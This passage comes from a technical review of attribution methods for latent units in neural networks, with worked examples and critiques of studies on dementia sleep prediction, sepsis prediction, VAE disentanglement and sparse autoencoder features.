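Let the baseline be (1, 1, 0) and the input (3, 2, −1). Then z_1 rises from 1 to 5, and z_2 from 1 to 3. The derivative of z_1 with respect to x_1 is x_2, which averages 1.5 along the line from the baseline to the input. Since x_1 rises by 2, its score is 3. The derivative with respect to x_2 is x_1, which averages 2, and x_2 rises by 1, so its score is 2. The derivative with respect to x_3 is always 1, and x_3 falls by 1, so its score is −1. The three scores sum to 4, the change in z_1.

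Moving one feature at a time, with the others at the baseline, changes z_1 by 2, 1 and −1. These changes sum to only 2 because z_1 contains a product, so part of its shift occurs only when x_1 and x_2 change together. This interaction is (3 − 1) · (2 − 1) = 2, and the straight line divides it equally between the two features.

Crabbé and colleagues define the line for the whole input, so all the features move together, but Chen and colleagues write it for feature i alone, as x̂_i + λ(x_i − x̂_i). A programmer who implemented this formula literally, holding the other features fixed, would miss every interaction between features.

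Chen and colleagues then divide each score by the size of the unit's shift and call the result the feature's impact:

p_(i,s) = j_(i,s) / |z_s − ẑ_s|

For z_1, the impacts are 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25. The paper describes the absolute value of an impact as the feature's shift relative to the total shift. Because the total is a net figure, impacts can exceed 1. For example, if one feature raises a unit by 5 and another lowers it by 4, the net shift is 1 and the impacts are 5 and −4.

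For one unit and one pair of samples, the denominator is the same positive number for every feature, so dividing by it doesn't change their ranking. The rest of the algorithm uses only this ranking, so the integrated Jacobian alone would produce the same final result. The division would matter if one averaged impacts over many pairs, because it would keep pairs with large shifts from dominating. It is undefined when the unit has the same value in both samples, because the denominator is then zero.

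### How the algorithm builds a heat map

One pair of samples gives little information about a unit's general behaviour, so the algorithm draws m training samples, balanced between the outcome classes, and a small set of baselines. For each baseline, it selects the k samples whose latent vectors differ most from the baseline's. It computes the impacts for every resulting pair and keeps the l features with the highest impact on each unit. A heat map with one row per unit and one column per feature shows how often each feature is among those l. Sorting the impacts in the opposite order gives a second heat map, which shows the features that lower each unit most.

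For example, with 10 baselines, k = 20 and l = 5, no cell can exceed 200. If the algorithm picked five of 36 features at random for each pair, each feature would average about 28. A count of 30 would therefore be close to chance, while a count of 150 would mean that the feature was consistently among the most influential.

Chen and colleagues choose dissimilar pairs because most units barely change between similar samples, which makes it hard to tell what drives them. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two latent vectors, which ignores the vectors' lengths. In the worked example, the latent vectors (1, 1) and (5, 3) have a cosine similarity of 8/√68, or about 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so the algorithm would treat them as nearly identical even though z_1 has grown fivefold. The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −4) are at right angles and so have a similarity of 0, yet the first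 unit has the same value in both. Choosing pairs separately for each unit, by how much that unit changes, would fit the stated purpose better.

The counts also ignore the size of each impact, so a feature that barely makes the list in every pair scores higher than one that has by far the largest impact in half of them. The published algorithm sets no minimum impact for listing a feature. With l = 2, the list of features that lower z_1 in the example would therefore contain x_3 and x_2, even though x_2 raises z_1.

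A positive impact means that the feature pushed the unit up between the baseline and the other sample. This happens when either a feature with a positive derivative rises or one with a negative derivative falls, so a positive impact does not necessarily mean that high values of the feature raise the unit. To tell these cases apart, Chen and colleagues plot the unit against its top features.

### From a unit's features to the prediction

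A heat map describes units, so explaining a prediction takes another step. Chen and colleagues rank the units by their SHAP values for the output, then look up the top unit's most influential features. This is easy to follow, but it ignores the features' effects through all the other units.

Suppose the output in the worked example is −2·z_1 + z_2, which falls from −1 to −7. Because the output is a weighted sum of the units, each feature's contribution is the same weighted sum of its integrated Jacobian scores:

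| Feature | Effect on z_1 | Effect on z_2 | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| x_2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| x_3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | −6 |

The unit z_1 matters most, since it lowers the output by 8 while z_2 raises it by 2. The feature x_3 has the smallest effect on z_1. Yet its total effect on the output is as large as that of x_2, in the opposite direction, because its effects through the two units add up while those of x_2 partly cancel. Keeping only the top two features of z_1 would leave out x_3.

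The terms in these sums are conductances, the parts of a feature's attribution that flow through each unit. When the output is a weighted sum of the units, its derivative with respect to each unit is a constant weight, which can move outside the integral, leaving

Cond_i^s = w_s · j_(i,s)

Summing over the features gives w_s · (z_s − ẑ_s), the unit's weight times its shift. Dhamdhere and colleagues offer this as a sanity check because it is the obvious answer for a linear model. Crabbé and colleagues prove the corresponding result for features: applying the final linear layer to a feature's integrated Jacobian gives that feature's integrated gradient. For a classifier, this holds for the score before the model converts it to a probability.

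The dementia model's final layer is linear, so Chen and colleagues could have used its weights, without SHAP, to combine the features' effects through all the units. If SHAP replaces absent units with their averages, a unit's SHAP value in a linear layer is its weight times its distance from the average, whereas the heat map compares samples that the algorithm chose for being far apart. Multiplying the two scores would therefore not give a feature's influence on any particular prediction, even with the sizes restored.

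How much a single top unit explains depends on the network. In an image classifier with more than 5,000 filters, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the filters with the highest conductance, and the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 removals. Only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten. They also tried a score that integrates the output's derivative with respect to a unit but ignores how far the input moves that unit. Removing the top ten filters by this score changed only 5 of the 100 predictions. In a classifier of written reviews, though, they found that a relatively large number of filters influenced every prediction, so an explanation based on one unit would miss most of what happened in a network of that kind.

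*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies conductance to cross-encoders, networks that process a search query and a document together and score how well the two match. It uses the more efficient calculation from Shrikumar and colleagues.

### Neural controlled differential equations

Both of the medical models are neural controlled differential equations (neural CDEs), a type of network that Kidger, Morrill and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series*, designed for data with uneven gaps and missing values. Instead of updating its latent vector in jumps, as a recurrent network does, a neural CDE first joins the readings into a continuous curve x(t), and the vector then changes continuously as the curve does:

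z(t) = z(t_0) + ∫ f(z(s)) dx(s), with s running from t_0 to t

Here f is a neural network that outputs a matrix with one row per unit and one column per feature. Over a very short interval, each unit's change is the sum of the feature changes, each multiplied by the matching entry in that unit's row. If no feature changes, the latent vector stays the same. Kidger and colleagues include time as a feature so their model can also respond to time passing. The starting vector z(t_0) is computed from the first reading, and a linear layer usually makes the final prediction.

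This creates a difficulty for the integrated Jacobian. The latent vector at hour 36 depends on the whole curve up to that point, so it is not a function of the readings at hour 36 alone. Chen and colleagues propose a shortcut based on the chain rule:

∂z/∂x = (∂z/∂t) · (dt/dx) = f · (dx/dt) · (dt/dx) = f

The model already computes the matrix f when it makes a prediction, so the shortcut needs only this forward pass and no backpropagation through the sequence. Chen and colleagues state that the shortcut requires x(t) to be approximated by an invertible function, meaning that each value of x corresponds to a single time.

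That condition is hard for a heart rate to meet, because heart rates rise and fall. The cancellation also works only for a single feature. Suppose two features rise at rates of 1 and 2, and the unit's row in f is (3, 1). The unit then rises at a rate of 3·1 + 1·2 = 5. Dividing by the first feature's rate gives 5, but its entry in f is 3. The entry is the unit's immediate response to a small change in that feature, not the derivative of the unit with respect to the feature's history.

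### Earlier inputs that the shortcut misses

A small example shows what this leaves out. Suppose a neural CDE has two features, x_1 and x_2, and two units, z_1 and z_2, which start at zero. The row of f for z_1 is (1, 0), so z_1 changes by the same amount as x_1. The row for z_2 is (0, z_1), so z_2 changes by the change in x_2 times the current value of z_1. In the first hour, x_1 rises from 0 to 3 and then stays there, which brings z_1 to 3. In the second hour, x_2 rises from 0 to 1, which brings z_2 to 3 as well.

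At that point, the row for z_2 is (0, 3), and the shortcut assigns x_1 no influence on z_2. But if x_1 had risen to 4 in the first hour, z_2 would have ended at 4. The first hour's reading affected z_2 through z_1, which stored it until x_2 changed.

Integrating from a baseline does not recover the missing influence. If both features stay at zero throughout the baseline, then at a fraction λ of the way from the baseline to the input, z_1 ends at 3λ, so the row for z_2 is (0, 3λ). The shortcut gives x_1 a score of 0 and x_2 a score of ∫₀¹ 3λ dλ = 1.5, which together account for half of the shift of 3 in z_2. Differentiating through the whole sequence gives each feature a score of 1.5, which accounts for the full shift.

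Completeness therefore allows an easy check, which is to add up a unit's scores for each pair of samples and compare the total with the unit's actual shift. Apart from numerical error, any gap would measure how much influence came from earlier inputs carried in the latent vector. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

*A Study of Posterior Stability for Time-Series Latent Diffusion* (2024) derives the full version for a hidden state that depends on a sequence. This version moves all the earlier inputs together along a line from a baseline sequence and gives each feature at each earlier time step its own term, and the terms add up to the change in the hidden state. The drawback is a much larger set of scores. For a model with 136 features, a unit at hour 36 would have 136 × 36 = 4,896 scores instead of 136.

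Both medical models receive cumulative features, such as a running total of blood pressure readings, which partly make up for the shortcut. A running total at hour 36 includes earlier readings, so the shortcut can account for them through the total. The shortcut still misses whatever the model stored in its latent vector. It may also bias the rankings towards cumulative features, since earlier inputs can only be counted through them.

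Reading the rows of a heat map as a timeline is also risky because the latent vector at a given hour may depend on later readings. *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Online Prediction Tasks* (2021) points out this problem in the original neural CDE. That model joins the readings with a natural cubic spline, a smooth curve whose shape between any two readings depends on all the others. With this curve, the latent vector at hour 36 would already reflect the reading at hour 40. Chen and colleagues describe neural CDEs as able to work online, but they do not specify which curve they used. The dependence does no harm when a model predicts only after seeing the full sequence, as theirs do. It would matter to someone who took a unit's value at hour 36 as what the model could have known by then.

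### Daytime activity and waking at night

The first experiment used data from 91 homes in an ongoing study of dementia care. Motion sensors recorded activity in several rooms, door sensors recorded openings, and a mat under the mattress recorded sleep. The model used household data from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. to predict whether the participant would be awake for more than half of their time in bed that night.

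Each sample covered 12 hourly steps with 36 features. Some were hourly activity counts, such as the number of kitchen sensor activations. Others summarized the day so far, such as the number of hours with any kitchen activity or the highest hourly count. The model had four units at each step, and all 48 fed into the final linear layer.

Chen and colleagues print the two heat maps for one of the four units, z_1. Each map has a row for every hour, showing which features enter or leave the unit's list during the day. SHAP ranked a different unit, z_2(t_11), first for the prediction. Numbering starts from 0, so this is the third unit at the twelfth and last hour. Two of the features that most often raised its value were the running total of lounge activity and the number of hours with activity at the front door.

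A scatter plot showed that the unit tended to be high when lounge activity was low and front-door activity was spread over many hours. The two features worked in opposite directions, although both had a positive impact. High values of the unit lowered the predicted chance of a wakeful night. The model therefore seems to have associated better sleep with days of many comings and goings and little time in the lounge.

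That pattern is believable and more informative than a ranking of single features. However, the scatter plot again relies on observed responses, without changing the inputs. Someone who is often out of the house spends less time in the lounge, so front-door and lounge activity are probably correlated, and the unit may respond to only one of them. Rerunning the model with front-door activity changed and lounge activity held fixed would separate their effects.

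The pattern may also arise because participants who go out often are healthier and sleep better on most nights, whatever they did that day. Comparing active and quiet days within the same home would help distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues do not report such a comparison. With 91 homes, a few unusual households could also have a large effect on the pattern.

### Low running totals and sepsis

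The second experiment used intensive-care records from a 2019 competition on the early detection of sepsis. The organisers' paper, *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), reports 40,336 patients from two hospital systems in the public data. Chen and colleagues, who used 12,000 of these patients, give the total as 40,366. Each sample covered the first 72 hours in intensive care and had 136 features at each hour, built from 34 vital signs and laboratory values and their cumulative versions. The model had 144 units, two per hour, and predicted whether the patient would develop sepsis.

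The unit with the largest SHAP values was z_0(t_35), the first unit at the 36th hour. Its three most influential features were the running totals of systolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation and respiration rate. When all three totals were low, the unit's value tended to be high, which raised the predicted risk of sepsis.

A running total can be low because the readings were low or because there were few of them, so the model may not have learned to look for persistently low blood pressure and poor oxygen levels. Chen and colleagues rescaled each original feature to lie between 0 and 1, then shifted it to lie between 1 and 2. If a patient's record did not cover the full 72 hours, they filled the missing hours with 0. A missing hour therefore adds less to a total than even the lowest possible reading.

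If Chen and colleagues calculated the totals after rescaling, a patient with mid-range readings of 1.5 at every hour would have a total of 36 × 1.5 = 54 at hour 36, but only 30 if the record stopped after 20 hours. Even the highest possible readings for 20 hours would total 40, barely more than the 36 from the lowest possible readings for all 36 hours. The difference between complete and shortened records would be even larger if they also set the totals themselves to 0 in missing hours.

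Short records are common in these data. The middle half of stays lasted between 15 and 82 hours for patients with sepsis, and between 25 and 47 hours for the others, so most patients had missing hours to fill. The shortest records were more common among patients with sepsis, so a unit that only detected very short records could help predict the outcome.

The three features fit this explanation well, because a short record lowers all of the totals whatever the patient's condition. Low blood pressure and low oxygen saturation are also signs of serious illness, but the model associated a low respiration total with higher risk, whereas doctors usually treat fast breathing as the warning sign for sepsis. This does not prove that the unit measures the length of the record, and Chen and colleagues do not test whether it does. They could have done so by repeating the analysis on patients with complete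 records up to hour 36, or by replacing each total with the average over the recorded hours.

Other work on the same data shows that how often each feature is measured can help predict sepsis. Kidger and colleagues trained neural CDEs on the first 72 hours of each stay, with and without running counts of each feature's measurements. Adding the counts raised the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, from 0.776 to 0.880. This was the largest improvement among the five types of model they compared. Only 10.3% of the possible values in the data had been recorded, and doctors may measure patients more often when they are worried about them.

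Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, found that the benefit of adding indicators of which values were present depends on the task. They trained recurrent networks on data from one of two hospital systems and tested them on the other. The indicators improved predictions made from a patient's entire record. When the networks predicted sepsis hour by hour, using only the data up to that point, they did slightly better without the indicators, which led to earlier detection but also to more false alarms.

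Measurement patterns may also fail to carry over to another hospital. Reyna and colleagues report that the competition's algorithms generally performed much worse at a third hospital system, whose data the teams had not seen. Algorithms that relied on how a given hospital collected its data were particularly likely to perform worse there.

An explanation based on running totals could therefore be faithful to the model and still mislead a doctor. The unit may depend on the three totals, as the heat map indicates, but a low total may reflect a short stay rather than low readings. The timing is also a problem because Chen and colleagues defined the task as predicting sepsis within 72 hours of admission from data covering those same 72 hours. For some patients, the model may have seen readings taken after sepsis had begun.

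### Untested steps and later methods

Chen and colleagues do not report the accuracy of either model, so it is unclear how well the patterns apply to patients in general. They also did not test whether the explanations are faithful. A deletion test could replace input values with another patient's and measure the change in both the latent unit and the prediction. Setting z_2(t_11) or z_0(t_35) to its average value and rerunning the final layer would show how many predictions depend on it. Crabbé and colleagues' projected Jacobian, which summarizes a feature's effect across all units, passed a deletion test on images of digits, but that result does not show that a different score would work in a different kind of network.

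The heat maps also depend on choices whose effects Chen and colleagues did not measure. Different baselines, a longer list of features or another training run could each change which features rank highest. Comparing the shortcut with derivatives taken through the full sequence would be especially useful, because the shortcut is the part of the method most likely to omit something the model uses.

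They acknowledge that after the algorithm finds the influential features, a person still has to work out how these relate to the units and the output. For future work, they suggest algorithms that find interpretable patterns automatically, causal analysis of the selected features, and probabilistic models of how those features vary together. Causal analysis could address the doubts about front-door activity and short records if it included changing the inputs and rerunning the model.

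*FADEx* (2026) uses a related approach for dimensionality reduction, which compresses data into a few coordinates, often for plotting. It estimates the Jacobian separately at each data point. The column for a feature shows in which direction, and how strongly, a small change in that feature would move the point in the reduced space. These separate scores can show that a feature matters in one region of the data and not in another, a difference that disappears in a heat map that adds up counts from many pairs. Because the scores are local, they share the weakness of gradient saliency where a function is flat.

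## What saliency maps of single latent units show in autoencoders

The heat maps for dementia care and sepsis are based on the assumption that a unit's most influential features describe what the unit stands for. Researchers can test this assumption on images, because a unit's scores form a saliency map that a person can inspect, and they can train an autoencoder to try to give each unit a separate meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) ran such a test in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, after developing a score for the latent state as a whole.

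### One score for the whole latent state

Attribution methods need a single number to explain. A classifier supplies one, the score of the predicted class, but an encoder, the part of an autoencoder that computes the latent vector, outputs many numbers without known meanings. Label-free importance, Crabbé and van der Schaar's solution, combines them into one:

g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = Σ_j f_j(x) · f_j(x̃)

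Here f is the encoder, x is the input to explain, and x̃ is a copy of x that may vary. The inner product g(x̃) multiplies the latent vectors f(x) and f(x̃) unit by unit and adds the products. The vector f(x) stays fixed while x̃ moves from the baseline to x. A feature's label-free importance is its ordinary attribution score for g. If the attribution method is linear in the model, as integrated gradients is, this score equals the sum of the feature's scores for the individual units, each weighted by the unit's value at x.

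Completeness carries over. When x̃ reaches x, g equals the squared length of the latent vector, so with integrated gradients and a baseline x', the label-free scores b_i satisfy

Σ_i b_i = ‖f(x)‖² − ⟨f(x), f(x')⟩

Crabbé and colleagues had earlier proposed a different summary, the projected Jacobian. It takes a feature's integrated Jacobian j_i, which has one entry per unit, and measures how far it points in the direction of the latent vector's overall shift from its baseline value h⁰ to h:

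p_i = ⟨h − h⁰, j_i⟩ / ⟨h − h⁰, h − h⁰⟩

A feature's score is positive if it pushed the latent state in the direction the state moved, and negative if it pushed the opposite way. In its original use, j_i comes from each of the other patients whose latent vectors make up the mixture, and the scores add up to 1 after weighting by each patient's share of the mixture. When a single input is explained by itself, the scores add up to 1 without weighting.

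The three-feature example from the previous section shows both scores. Its latent vector (z_1, z_2) moves from (1, 1) to (5, 3):

| Feature | Effect on z_1 | Effect on z_2 | Label-free importance | Projected Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 0.6 |
| x_2 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 0.5 |
| x_3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 26 | 1 |

Label-free importance weights each unit by its value (5 and 3), while the projected Jacobian weights it by its change (4 and 2). This matters if a unit has a large constant part. Adding 20 to z_2 everywhere would make no real difference, since the next layer could subtract it again, and the projected Jacobian would stay the same. But the label-free scores would become 15, 33 and 18, and x_1 would drop from first place to last.

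Crabbé and van der Schaar justify their weights by noting that an inactive unit often has a value of zero and so adds nothing to the sum. However, a unit also adds nothing if its value was high at the baseline and the input reduced it to zero, even though the input changed it a great deal.

Swapping or rotating the axes of the latent space changes neither score, but a rotation does change the saliency map of a single unit, because it mixes the units together. Single-unit maps are therefore worth reading only if something in the training gives the individual axes a role.

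### Masking the top-ranked inputs

To check label-free importance, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the highest-scoring inputs with baseline values and measured the distance between the old and new latent vectors. This is a deletion test on the latent state instead of the prediction. They ran it on three encoders:

| Model | Data | Latent units | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | MNIST, handwritten digits | 4 | Black |
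| LSTM autoencoder | ECG5000, single heartbeats | 64 | Average normal heartbeat |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 512 | Blurred copy of the image |

The denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise from images. SimCLR learns to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar latent vectors. The LSTM reads a heartbeat one measurement at a time over 140 time steps and learns to reconstruct it from the final hidden state. It learned from 2,919 normal heartbeats but was tested only on abnormal ones, so its scores show at which moments an abnormal beat's departure from the average changed the hidden state.

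In all three models, masking the top-ranked inputs shifted the latent state much more than masking random ones. The first few inputs had the largest effect, and integrated gradients did best among the attribution methods.

The random control was a weak comparison on MNIST, though. Most pixels in these images are already black, so replacing a random pixel with black usually changes nothing. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a score of zero, so the method picks bright pixels first whatever the encoder does. Drawing random pixels from the digit itself would have been a fairer control. The same problem affects the heartbeats to a lesser degree, at time steps where an abnormal beat is close to the average.

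In a second test on MNIST, Crabbé and van der Schaar removed the top-ranked pixels from the dataset and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. This avoids testing an encoder on partly erased digits that it never saw in training. Removing the top-ranked pixels raised the error more than removing random ones. This shows that the top-ranked pixels contain information that is hard to replace, but a retrained network may use the remaining pixels differently from the original.

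Crabbé and colleagues also compared the projected Jacobian with a stronger baseline, integrated gradients computed for the classifier's output. They blacked out the pixels each method ranked highest in 500 digit images, then measured how much less accurately a mixture of these images' latent vectors reproduced another image's latent vector. Accuracy fell more with the projected Jacobian's pixels when few were removed, but the two methods were equivalent when more were removed. The pixels that matter most to the latent state can therefore differ from those that matter most to the prediction.

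Tests based on masking may be less informative for newer image networks. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) compared 14 attribution methods on 10 networks, mostly vision transformers, and found that a common masking-based score was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed. They explain that these networks often make the same prediction even when an important region is missing. Their own method also attributes outputs that involve no labels, such as the similarity between an image and a caption, and they judge it partly by whether its scores add up to the output.

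### Encoders with different training tasks

Crabbé and van der Schaar next tested whether encoders with the same architecture rely on the same pixels when trained for different tasks. On MNIST, they trained a classifier and autoencoders that reproduced images, removed noise or filled in missing pixels. Correlations between the encoders' label-free saliency maps ranged from .31 to .44. The highest was between the reconstruction autoencoder and the classifier, so training with labels did not make an encoder's maps unusually different from the others.

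They concluded that the encoders are not interchangeable, and noted that the maps of where two people look in an image correlate about as strongly. They ran the experiment five times but did not report the correlation between encoders trained on the same task from different random starts. If that were also about .4, the differences would come from chance in training rather than from the task.

### Autoencoders that aim to separate their units

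The experiment that bears most directly on single units used variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each unit, and the decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from these distributions. Training balances the reconstruction error against a penalty that keeps the distributions close to a standard normal distribution. A β-VAE multiplies the whole penalty by a factor β, while a TC-VAE multiplies only the part that measures dependence between units. With β = 1, both are ordinary VAEs. Higher values are meant to encourage disentanglement, in which each unit responds to only one factor that varies across the images, such as the position of a shape.

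Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 20 models of each type at β = 1, 5 and 10, or 120 models per dataset. The models had three latent units for MNIST and six for dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in position, size and rotation. They computed a saliency map for each unit's mean and averaged the correlations between the maps of different units. If disentangled units depend on different parts of the image, this average should fall as β rises.

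As β increased, the average correlation between the saliency maps tended to fall slightly on MNIST (Spearman rank correlation of −.15) and rise on dSprites (+.43). The dSprites model with the least correlated maps was a TC-VAE with β = 1, which has no extra pressure towards disentanglement.

Even in the models with the least correlated maps, single units were hard to interpret. One MNIST unit responded to one image but not to a similar one. One dSprites unit focused on the interior of a square in one image and only on its edges in another.

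Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the result by the difference between a factor and a feature. The position and size of a shape are separate factors, but a network can compute both from the shape's edges. For example, a one-dimensional bar from L to R has position (L + R)/2 and width R − L. A unit for position and a unit for width would both depend on L and R, so a list of top features would be identical for both. The units differ in how they combine these features, since moving both ends to the right by the same amount changes the position but not the width.

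Two details of the method complicate the comparison. First, the baseline was again a black image, so under the formula a black pixel scores zero for every unit. On dSprites this confines every map to the shape, so the method itself produces some overlap. Second, the correlation keeps the signs of the scores. Two units that respond to exactly the same pixels in opposite directions have a correlation of −1, so a low average correlation does not necessarily mean that the units use different pixels.

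An additional measure in the paper's appendix ignores the signs. It asks how evenly each pixel's attribution is spread over the units, using the entropy

S = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

where p_j is unit j's share of the pixel's total absolute score. Entropy fell as β rose, with Spearman correlations of −.56 on MNIST and −.76 on dSprites, so disentanglement did concentrate each pixel's influence on fewer units. Yet the values stayed fairly close to their maximum, which means that several units still responded to each pixel.

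Entropy can also fall without units specialising. With three equally sensitive units, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. If one unit stops responding to anything, the entropy falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the other two still overlap completely. Crabbé and van der Schaar noticed a nearly inactive unit in one dSprites model, and a heavier penalty in a β-VAE is known to make units inactive.

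### What shared features leave open

The experiment shows that raising β does not reliably give units separate saliency maps. The maps alone cannot establish whether two units represent the same thing. Units with similar maps can represent different things, as the bar example shows, and units with different maps could track the same factor through different features that vary together.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also used β as a proxy for disentanglement without measuring what each unit encoded. The factors behind dSprites are known, so one could change only a shape's position, find the units whose values change, and check whether their saliency maps indicate position at all. Without such a test, it is unclear how many units had a single meaning that a map could show.

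The result may not carry over to clinical data. A pixel means little by itself, and its role changes whenever the shape moves, whereas "respiration rate" refers to the same quantity in every patient. A short list of named features therefore rules out more possible meanings than a patch of pixels does, but two units with the same top features can still mean different things to a doctor. For example, one unit could compute pulse pressure, which is systolic minus diastolic blood pressure, and another could compute mean arterial pressure, which is roughly a third of the systolic plus two thirds of the diastolic. Training penalties that tie each unit to a few features shorten the list without removing this ambiguity.

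### Tests of single units since 2025

Much recent work on single units uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express the internal vector of a large network using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually name such a unit after the images, or parts of images, that activate it most.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, compared attribution with looking at where a unit is most active, using units from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Starting from a blank image, they inserted patches of the original in order of importance and recorded how quickly the unit's activation recovered. It recovered much faster with the patches that attribution ranked highly than with those where the unit was most active. One unit, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but the response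 was caused by spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image. They inspected 100 units per layer by hand, and at layer 22 about 14% were active away from the patches that caused their response. This is good evidence that attribution identifies a unit's inputs better than the location of its activation does, though the label "despair" is still a person's guess.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of units that were active on nearly the same images and regions but represented different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. To tell them apart, they raised or lowered one unit and used a decoder to turn the changed internal state into a picture. They then tested whether these pictures helped a language model predict which of two new images would activate a unit more, where guessing would be right half the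 time. Adding the pictures to examples of high and low activation improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points (for example, from 73.0% to 74.8% on one set of bird photographs), and lowered it by 0.7 in the eighth.

The gains were small, and control over the units was imperfect. The measured activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time for units that describe single patches, and 87.0% of the time for units that describe the whole image.

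In language models, a unit's trigger can also differ from its apparent meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected units that seemed to indicate reasoning, then inserted a few associated words or word fragments into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the units, depending on the model and dataset. For those units, an attribution map that highlighted the inserted words would correctly show what triggered the unit, even though the label "reasoning" would be wrong.

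*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) applies integrated gradients to groups of latent dimensions in a language model and warns that, over long texts, the scores usually concentrate too much on the most recent token. The method holds the model's attention weights fixed because this gave more plausible results, but plausibility doesn't establish that the results are faithful to the model's computation.

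Sometimes no single unit carries the information of interest. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) tested each of the 64 latent dimensions of an autoencoder trained on bus trips. The best one predicted delays with an AUC of only 0.606, where 0.5 is chance, while all 64 together reached 0.771. Even an accurate saliency map of the best dimension could explain little about how the full latent state distinguishes late buses from punctual ones.

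## Models built so that each latent state traces back to few inputs

An alternative to explaining a network after training is to design it so that its structure shows which inputs affect its latent state. Some designs make it possible to calculate each input's contribution exactly. Others penalise connections during training, which removes most of the links between features and units.

### Exact contributions in input-switched affine networks

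Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the nonlinear function from the recurrent network. Their model reads text one character at a time and has a separate weight matrix W and bias vector b for each character in the alphabet:

h_t = W_(x_t) h_(t−1) + b_(x_t)

The character x_t selects the matrix and the bias. For a given text, every update only multiplies and adds, so the hidden state is a sum with one term per character:

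h_t = Σ_s W_(x_t) ⋯ W_(x_(s+1)) b_(x_s)

Each term is the bias of the character at time s multiplied by the matrices of all later characters. At s = 0, a learned starting state replaces the bias. A linear layer turns h_t into a score for each possible next character, so each score is also a sum of contributions from the characters already read.

Suppose a network has one unit, whose state starts at 0. Each character multiplies the state by its own W, then adds its own b. For the character "a", W = 0.5 and b = 2. For "b", W = −1 and b = 1. After "a" the state is 2. After "ab" it is −1 · 2 + 1 = −1, to which "a" contributes −2 and "b" contributes 1. After "aa" it is 0.5 · 2 + 2 = 3, to which the first "a" contributes 1. A character's contribution therefore depends on the characters after it but not on those before it. Murdoch and Szlam's corrected scores for LSTMs similarly multiply by later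 forget gates, but those gates depend on earlier words.

A character's contribution can differ from the effect of deleting it, even when the contributions sum exactly. Without "b", the state would have stayed at 2, so reading "b" lowered it by 3, but its contribution is +1 because the formula assigns the reversal of the earlier state to "a". The contributions also depend on where the hidden state has its zero. A network that stores h + 2 and subtracts 2 at the output makes identical predictions, but "a" now contributes −3 and "b" contributes 5, with the remainder coming from the starting state and the output constant. Zero acts as a baseline, and is as much a choice as the baseline in integrated gradients.

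Foerster and colleagues measured prediction loss in bits per character, where lower is better. On Text8, a set of Wikipedia text with 27 distinct characters, their network scored 1.58 with about 1.3 million parameters, against 1.59 for a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM of the same size. With 80,000 parameters it did worse than the others, scoring 1.92 against 1.85 for the LSTM. The gap was larger on the Billion Word Benchmark, where their network scored 1.36 with 41 million parameters and an LSTM scored 1.1 with 44 million. A fully linear network that used the same matrix for every character scored 3.1 on Text8, so switching matrices by character is essential.

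In one example, the network predicts the next letter after "annual reve", which could be "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". Adding the contributions from "annual" changes the higher-scoring letter from "r" to "n".

The average size of a character's contribution fell exponentially at two rates, quickly over the first ten or so characters and more slowly after that. Foerster and colleagues suggested that the fast decay occurs within words and the slow decay across words and sentences. When they limited the sum to the most recent characters, predictions improved rapidly as the limit rose from 0 to 10 characters and then levelled off, which confirms that the large recent contributions matter.

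These contributions are exact, but there are many of them because every earlier character makes one. Individual units also have no special status, since any invertible change of coordinates leaves the predictions the same. Foerster and colleagues used this fact to explain completely how a 35-unit network performed a very simple task, counting how deeply two types of bracket were nested. In suitable coordinates, the network used only 24 dimensions, which held the current and previous counts. The matrix for "[" raised one count by one and left the other unchanged.

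The design needs a matrix for each possible input, so it does not apply directly to continuous measurements such as blood pressure. Foerster and colleagues left that extension to future work. Even with 729 character pairs as inputs, their network scored 3.55 bits per pair, worse than the 3.4 of an LSTM of equal size.

*NeuroView-RNN* (Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2022) keeps the ordinary recurrent update and simplifies only the step from hidden states to prediction. Its classifier sets negative hidden values to zero and adds up the hidden states from all time steps, each with its own weights. This often improved accuracy on short sensor recordings, but on film reviews the GRU version scored 88% to 90%, about two points below an ordinary GRU. The weights show how strongly each unit at each step counts towards a class, but not which inputs, recent or earlier, determined that unit's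 value.

### Autoencoders with sparse decoders

In an ordinary VAE, every latent unit can affect every reconstructed feature. Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis*, proposed the output-interpretable VAE (oi-VAE), which limits each unit to a few groups of features, such as the angles of one joint. Each group g has its own decoder network f_g, with a matrix W_g in front of it:

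x_g ≈ f_g(W_g z)

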